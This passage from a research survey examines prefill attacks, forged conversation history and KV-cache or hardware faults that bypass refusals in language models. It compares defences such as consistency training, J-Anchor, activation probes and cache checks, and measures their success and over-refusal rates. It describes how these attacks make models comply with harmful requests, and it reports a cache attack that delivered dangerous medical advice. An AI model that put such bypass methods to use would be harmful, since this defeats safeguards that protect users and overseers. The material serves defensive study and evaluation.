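where $\hat{y}$ is the prefill. It fell to 0% across 50 prefills. A result of zero means that the prefills no longer increased compliance, not that the models refused every harmful request.

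Three related methods, which tried to make the model's internal activity, rather than its answers, match across two versions of an input, did not help against prefills. This is probably because they compare activity at the tokens the two versions share. A prefill comes after the request and can't change what the model computed for the request, so there is little difference to train on.

Training that isn't aimed at prefill attacks protects against them less reliably. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method meant mainly to stop attacks in the prompt. Across five models, it cut the average success rate of prefill attacks from 50% to 22%, but the rate for Llama 3 8B was still at least 83.5%.

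For reasoning models, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts half of the training examples with misleading reasoning. Harmful requests come with reasoning in favour of helping, and harmless requests with reasoning in favour of refusing, so the model has to learn to correct both mistakes. The paper generates its test prefills the same way as its training prefills, so success in those tests wouldn't show that the model can handle other kinds of prefill.

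Recovery training works against anyone who can only supply text, whether through a service or on their own computer, but a fault that deletes the part of the model responsible for refusing could still defeat it. Horvath and colleagues therefore suggest that developers spread refusal behaviour across the whole model, so that no single component is essential to it.

### Checking the reply as the model writes

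The server can also intervene during a reply, without changing the model's weights. *Any-Depth Alignment* uses the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, where the model's recognition of harm is easiest to detect. At regular intervals, the server copies the reply so far and adds the marker to the end of the copy. In the "rethinking" version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens. If they contain a refusal, the server stops the original reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

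In the second version, a probe trained on harmful and harmless conversations reads the activations at the inserted marker, without waiting for the model to write anything. It stops the reply if the activations indicate harm. In the paper's tests, it caught nearly all harmful prefills, even those of 2,500 tokens. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds because the server reuses the KV cache.

Rethinking also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Without the defence, the model refused fewer than 25% of requests with a 100-token prefill. With the defence, it refused over 95%, even when the prefill had 500 tokens. Both versions of the defence can let some harmful text through before the next check.

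### J-Anchor

J-Anchor, the defence by Yang and colleagues, tries to restore the refusal signal that fades during a prefill. It works in four steps:

1. Before the model goes into use, the operator finds directions in its activations that correspond to words of refusal and words about harm. The operator measures their usual strength in 500 harmless conversations. Later readings become scores, where zero is the harmless average and one is a standard deviation above it.
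2. When a request arrives, the software reads both scores at the start of the assistant's turn. The model has processed the request by then, but not the prefill, so these "anchor" scores reflect its response to the request alone.
3. The software takes the higher of the two scores in each of three layers and averages them. If the average is 0.75 or less, it leaves the model alone.
4. Otherwise, it sets a target for the refusal signal and strengthens the signal wherever it falls short.

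With $z_R$ and $z_H$ for the anchor scores for refusal and harm, and $z_t$ for the refusal score at token $t$, the target and the shortfall are

$$z^* = \rho \max(z_R, z_H), \qquad \text{shortfall} = \max(0,\; z^* - z_t).$$

The strength $\rho$ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. If the anchor scores are 2 for refusal and 3 for harm, and $\rho$ is 2, the target is 6. If the refusal score at some word of the prefill is then 1, the software pushes the activations towards refusal in proportion to the shortfall of 5. Once the model is writing its own words, the software intervenes only if the refusal score drops below its anchor value.

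Yang and colleagues tested J-Anchor on four open-weight models. On three of them, it cut the success rate of a short fixed prefill from over 50% to at most 3.8%, and of a 500-token prefill from over 80% to at most 2.5%. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, long prefills still succeeded on up to 11.5% of requests.

To measure unnecessary refusals, the researchers used harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. On one set of these requests, the refusal rate stayed at 7.6% for Llama 3.1 and rose from 12% to 16% for Gemma 4. The largest increase was on another set, from 11.7% to 17% for Qwen3.5. Accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems stayed within about three percentage points of the original, but without the third step, Qwen3.5's accuracy on the harder set fell from 87% to 43%.

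The team also tested other defences, including circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. These are the results on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones:

| Model and defence | Short prefill succeeds | 500-token prefill succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 65.2% | 90.4% | 7.6% |
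| Recovery training | 0.3% | 60.1% | 10.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.9% | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| Rethinking | 1.0% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Probe at the marker | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, no defence | 77.3% | 91.7% | 6.0% |
| Recovery training | 0.3% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.0% | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Rethinking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| Probe at the marker | 0.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
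| J-Anchor | 0.3% | 0.0% | 6.4% |

The last column depends heavily on the judge. When a DeepSeek model judged the same defences, the probe's rate of unnecessary refusals on Qwen3.5 was 4.8% instead of 40.8%, slightly lower than J-Anchor's 6.8%. The probe still lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on the two sets of mathematics problems by 8 and 12 points. Yang and colleagues had to train this probe themselves because *Any-Depth Alignment* hadn't released one for Qwen3.5.

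J-Anchor can protect a model only if the request itself looks risky at the start of the assistant's turn. In one test, an attacker led Qwen3.5 towards a harmful request over several messages and then added a 500-token prefill. J-Anchor switched on in 84 of 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful answer. It never switched on in the other 16, and 13 of those ended in a harmful answer.

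J-Anchor and both versions of *Any-Depth Alignment* stop an attacker who can write part of the reply but can't change the serving software. They suit companies that run the model themselves. These defenses could fail if a hardware fault corrupted the activations they read.

### Screening the text

A separate model can screen the conversation for harmful content, but it has to read the assistant's side as well as the user's message to catch a prefill. *Any-Depth Alignment* gave several such models harmful requests with 500-token prefills. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged between 91% and 95% of them, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged between 96% and nearly 100%. Llama Guard 4 also flagged 13% of ordinary exam questions in one test.

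A filter that screens the finished reply can catch harmful text whatever the cause, including a prefill, a damaged weight or a corrupted cache. But if the service displays words as the model writes them, the user may read the harmful part before the filter checks it. Checking more often takes more time and memory. For a 10,000-token reply, a check by a separate model took nearly 500 milliseconds.

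A filter that checks only the answer also can't detect advice that is harmful only to a particular person. In the BlockJack attack, a patient with signs of a heart attack received advice suited to mild chest pain. A filter that compared the advice with the patient's question might detect the problem. On a small device, the filter may run on the same chip as the model, and Horvath and colleagues note that an attacker could fault it in the same way.

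### Checking which cache belongs to whom

The remedy for BlockJack is closer to the device defences. vLLM's proposed patch keeps an independent record of the cache blocks that the scheduler has assigned to each request. Before the server uses an entry in the working table, it compares the entry with this record and rejects the entry if the two differ. The developers of Sonar, a serving system based on vLLM, wrote a similar patch. Wang and colleagues tested both patches, which rejected the corrupted entries and let normal requests finish. The checks slow the server somewhat because they run while it is generating replies.

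This check stops an attacker who uses a fault to redirect a request to someone else's cache. It has no effect on a prefill attack, because the prefill's cache blocks belong to the request. It also doesn't detect a flipped bit inside the right block, because the block's number is still correct. An authentication code on the cached keys and values could detect that.

A company can also run a separate copy of the serving system for each customer. Each copy has its own cache, so a corrupted entry can't lead to another customer's text. But the company gives up the savings from processing different customers' requests together and sharing cached text between customers.

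### Models that anyone can download

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software of their choice. Rules about who may write the assistant's text, signatures on reasoning, filters and cache checks all belong to the serving system, so they don't come with the weights. J-Anchor doesn't either, even though it acts inside the model, because the server has to run the code that changes the activations, and a developer who publishes that code can't make anyone use it.

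Recovery training and circuit breakers change the weights, so they come with the model. They can protect it against someone who only adds a prefill, but anyone who holds the weights can also change them. Qi and colleagues found that their retrained model was still vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

Some developers have tried to make refusals survive such changes. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two such safeguards in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* and found that simple attacks without further training could still get past them, with success rates of up to 96%. An additional defence they propose lowered the rates by 10% to 20%.

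A company that lets customers retrain a model but runs it on its own servers can keep a probe running on the model's activations, whereas someone with their own copy of the model can turn the probe off. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* still caught about 90% of harmful prefills after a Gemma 2 model was trained on harmful examples, so the activations still contained a clear sign of harm.

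## Should decoder-state inputs count as an attack surface separate from the prompt?

A system's attack surface is everything an attacker could use to influence it. For a language model, the prompt is the obvious part. Decoder-state inputs, such as prefills, invented conversation history, and cached keys and values, can change a reply while the prompt stays the same. Developers could treat these inputs as more ways to deliver a hostile prompt, or as a separate attack surface with its own threat model, tests, published scores and someone responsible for it.

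### What separate treatment would involve

A threat model states who the attacker is and what they can change. Brůna and colleagues assume an ordinary customer who can write text in the assistant's turn but can't see or change the model's weights. Hossain and colleagues assume someone who can use compromised or badly configured serving software to alter the keys in the KV cache while the model runs, but can't change the prompt or the weights. A company may face only one of these attackers.

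A test would give the model the same harmful requests with and without the added state. Gautam and colleagues score the difference in how often the model complies, but developers should publish both rates because the difference alone can mislead. Suppose one model complies with 2% of requests normally and 40% with a prefill, while another complies with 60% and 90%. The first model's rate rises by 38 percentage points and the second's by only 30, yet the second is much less safe in both conditions.

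The test attack also has to be strong enough to do some damage. Hossain and colleagues tried three defences against cache corruption on a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Under attack, Llama 2 scored 60% with each defence and 60% with none. The corruption was too mild for the test to show whether the defences worked.

Responsibility is harder to assign. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that one organisation often trains a model while others deploy it and build applications on it. The organisation that trains the model can teach it to recover from a harmful opening, but the one that runs it decides who may write the assistant's text. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, advises every team that deploys a language model to find out whether its API checks the order of messages. Such a check can reject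 a conversation that ends with a partly written reply.

### Different access, weaknesses and remedies

The simplest argument for separate treatment is that different people can set decoder-state inputs and the prompt. If a score combined attacks open only to developers with attacks open to anyone who can type a message, a chatbot's owner could learn little from it about the risk from customers.

Resistance to harmful prompts also doesn't predict resistance to prefills. In tests by Struppek and colleagues, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the large models that refused most often without a prefill. But the most effective kind of prefill still succeeded against it on over 90% of requests, compared with 74% for Z.ai's GLM-4.7.

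Attacks can differ as much in the resources they require as in their success rate. Brůna and colleagues argue that security means making an attack require far more resources than it is worth. One of the strongest early prompt attacks searched for text to add to the request, which took repeated calculations through the whole model. A prefill takes one short piece of text and almost no computing. A model can therefore take far more computing to attack through the prompt than through the start of its reply.

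The remedies differ too, and Gautam and colleagues give a technical reason in their June 2026 work on consistency training. Some of their methods train a model to match its internal activity across two versions of an input. This makes sense for a jailbreak prompt, which wraps a harmful request in misleading text, because text placed before the request changes what the model computes when it reads the request, and training can reduce that change.

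A prefill, which comes after the request, causes no such change. With $h_i$ for the activity at token $i$, $x$ for a request of $n$ tokens and $\hat{y}$ for the prefill,

$$h_i(x, \hat{y}) = h_i(x) \quad \text{for every } i \le n.$$

Training that compares activations tries to reduce the sum of the squared differences,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_i(x, \hat{y}) - h_i(x) \rVert^2,$$

which is already zero. The model gets no information about what to change. Methods that compare attention patterns at the same tokens have the same problem.

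The version that worked compares the model's outputs instead. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply when there is no prefill, and let $q_t$ be its probabilities for the next word after $t$ tokens of the prefill. For a prefill of $k$ tokens, training reduces the average divergence

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} D(p, q_t).$$

If the model would normally begin with a refusal, this trains it to be ready to refuse at every point along the prefill. Gautam and colleagues also added ordinary refusal examples to keep the model from learning to give the same compliant answer with and without the prefill.

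They tested the methods on 50 pairs of harmful requests and prefills from outside the training data. The table shows how many percentage points the prefills added to the compliance rate:

| What the training compares | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No consistency training | 52 | 36 |
| Activations in each layer | 50 | 80 |
| Attention patterns | 46 | 36 |
| Outputs | 0 | 0 |

The missing signal explains why most of the results for activations and attention are close to those of the untrained models, but not why comparing activations made Gemma so much worse. Output training had little effect on Llama's general knowledge, lowering its MMLU score from 59.4% to 58.6%.

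The ranking was very different on jailbreak prompts, where comparing attention patterns gave the largest average improvement across five models and comparing activations was a close second. A developer who chose a method by its results on prompts alone could therefore pick one that does nothing against prefills.

### The precedent from hardware certification

Hardware evaluators already test physical disturbance separately from the ordinary interface. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (the devices and programs that encrypt data and hold keys), has separate requirements for a module's interfaces and its physical security. A module receives a level from 1 to 4 in each applicable area, and its overall level is the lowest of these, so a well-designed interface can't make up for weak physical protection. At the higher levels, the physical requirements cover abnormal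 voltage and temperature.

Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating security products, makes a similar distinction for smartcards. The protection profile that chipmakers commonly use lists malfunction caused by environmental stress as one threat and abuse of the chip's functions as another. Smartcard evaluators also rate each attack's difficulty by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it takes.

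This precedent clearly supports separate tests for hardware faults in language models, but it gives less support to separate tests for prefills. Smartcard evaluators treat physical disturbance as special when it can stop the hardware from running its program correctly. In a prefill attack, the hardware and the serving software work as designed, so a smartcard evaluator would probably classify the attack as misuse of the interface.

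However, FIPS 140-3 also divides the interface into data inputs and control inputs. A user's message resembles data, while a token bias or an output schema resembles control. A prefill resembles both, because it is text that also sets part of the output the model would otherwise have generated. The standard's practice of scoring each area and reporting the lowest score would also suit language models, since an attacker can choose the weakest input they can reach.

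### How existing lists classify prefills

NIST's taxonomy has no separate class for prefills in its overview of attacks on generative AI. It classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls, which may be training data, queries to the model, outside resources the model reads, or the model itself. The closest technique it describes is "prefix injection", in which the attacker prompts the model to begin with an affirmative answer. NIST classifies this as a direct prompting attack.

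NIST's taxonomy lists token biases and temperature as examples of the control a customer with query access may have over generation. A customer's prefill would fit well beside them. A prefill on a downloaded model fits less well, because NIST defines control of the model as the ability to modify its parameters, and someone who prefills a reply on their own computer has that ability but doesn't use it.

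The jailbreak entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has a similar gap. The entry, which also appears as MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* in a companion catalogue of defences, covers adversarial prompts and changes to a model's weights or safety mechanisms, but a customer's prefill involves neither. The entry also lists two prompt strategies that resemble decoder-state inputs. One adds an agreeable word to the end of the prompt, much as a prefill puts one at the start of the reply. The other tells the model to use a strict format, which a schema would enforce.

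| Way to influence the reply | NIST's taxonomy | *ATLAS* jailbreak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for an affirmative opening | Prefix injection, a direct prompting attack | Adversarial prompting |
| Token bias | A form of control over generation | Not named |
| Prefill | No class of its own | Not named |
| Edited weights | Control of the model | Modified weights |

Two other *ATLAS* entries describe attacks similar to forging conversation history. In "context poisoning", an attacker puts malicious instructions in an AI agent's memory or a chat thread, where they keep affecting later replies. If several people share the thread, one person's message can change how the agent treats the others. MITRE describes attackers delivering these instructions through prompts, though, and doesn't mention a client that invents the model's earlier replies. The other entry, on manipulated chat history,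 covers attackers who edit a victim's conversation to hide what they have done.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, also publishes a list of ten risks for language-model applications. None of the headings in the 2025 edition concerns prefills. The first entry, prompt injection, includes jailbreaking.

These lists matter because companies use them to plan tests. A team could try every prompt strategy in the *ATLAS* jailbreak entry and still not learn how its model responds to a prefill. According to Brůna and colleagues, however, Anthropic names susceptibility to prefills as an evaluation criterion for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that resisted nearly all their attacks. For Google's Gemini 3, they mention only red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and external evaluation.

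### Objections to a separate surface

A sceptic can point out that a model reads a single sequence of tokens, so only the software around it separates decoder-state inputs from the prompt. Brůna and colleagues describe their own attack as a form of prompt injection. NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack on databases.

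NIST already separates attacks that reach the model through the same sequence. It uses the term "direct prompting attack" when the user writes the hostile text, and "indirect prompt injection" when someone else hides the text in a web page that the model reads. The model may receive the same words in both cases, but the attackers need different access and the defenders have different options. A prefill also differs from a prompt in the access an attacker needs and the options defenders have.

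The two attack surfaces overlap. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B only on jailbreak prompts, the extra compliance caused by prefills fell from 52 to 34 percentage points on another set of requests. Training on examples of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, also reduced it to 34 points. Defending against one kind of misleading text can therefore help against another, but most of the prefill effect remained, and a developer would need to test prefills to discover that.

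Another objection is that a prompt can also ask for a particular opening, so tests of prompts already cover the danger. If we ignore harmful replies that begin some other way, the chance that such a prompt works is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{opening}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{opening}).$$

Suppose a model begins its reply as an attacker's prompt asks 5% of the time, and continues harmfully after 60% of those openings. The prompt succeeds in only 3% of attempts, so the model looks safe. A prefill supplies the opening every time, which raises the success rate to 60%. Testing the prompt alone measures only the 3% rate, so it can't show how often the model continues harmfully once it has begun.

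The second factor also matters to companies that don't allow prefills. NIST describes automated attacks that search for prompts which make a model begin its response affirmatively. If such a prompt produced the opening 80% of the time, the success rate in this example would rise from 3% to 48%. A prefill test can reveal that weakness before anyone finds such a prompt. Consistent with this, Qi and colleagues found that training a model on harmful openings also made it more resistant to a prompt attack of this kind.

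For open-weight models, a prefill score can show how much effort misuse takes, since writing an opening is easier than editing a model. Critics can argue that prefill tests are pointless because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, and MITRE notes that people already share "uncensored" models in public collections. Resistance to prefills does add little protection against a determined person with their own copy.

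Many people also use open-weight models through a hosting company and can't edit the weights. Do found that both open-weight and closed models were vulnerable when a provider accepted prefills. For such a provider, a model's resistance to prefills is as relevant as its resistance to prompts.

The strongest objection to separate treatment is that some closed services have recently removed prefills. Amazon's Bedrock service, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the providers that Do lists as blocking them. A company that has closed this route could reasonably spend more of its testing on prompts. But Do found that the protection isn't universal, and an attacker may still be able to deliver the same opening another way, such as through a token bias. A company that blocks prefills for customers can still test them internally, because it controls the token sequence.

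### One label for very different attacks

A single category for all decoder-state inputs would cover both a text field that any customer can fill in and a memory fault that may take days to prepare. The two attacks need different skills and access, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, a hardened Llama 3 model never complied after a forced first word but usually complied when the researchers steered its activations, so an average of the two results would not show how vulnerable the model is to either attack.

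This objection is a good reason not to publish one score for everything outside the prompt. It doesn't count against separate tests, because the same reasoning would also keep prefills apart from prompts. A more useful division follows what the attacker can reach:

| What the attacker can reach | Inputs | Who can reduce the risk | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's ordinary controls | Prefills, earlier replies, reasoning text, sampling limits | The model's developer and the company that runs it | Harmful requests with and without the added input |
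| A cache shared with other customers | Stored keys and values | The company that runs the model and the authors of its serving software | Whether one customer's requests can change another's replies |
| The machine or its memory | Cache, activations, weights | The hardware maker and the company that runs the model | Whether faults change replies, and whether the system detects them |

Each model should have a published score for the first row, because resistance to prefills depends heavily on training. Results for the other two rows depend more on the serving software and hardware, so the developer's score could be wrong for another company that runs the same weights. That company would have to do its own tests.
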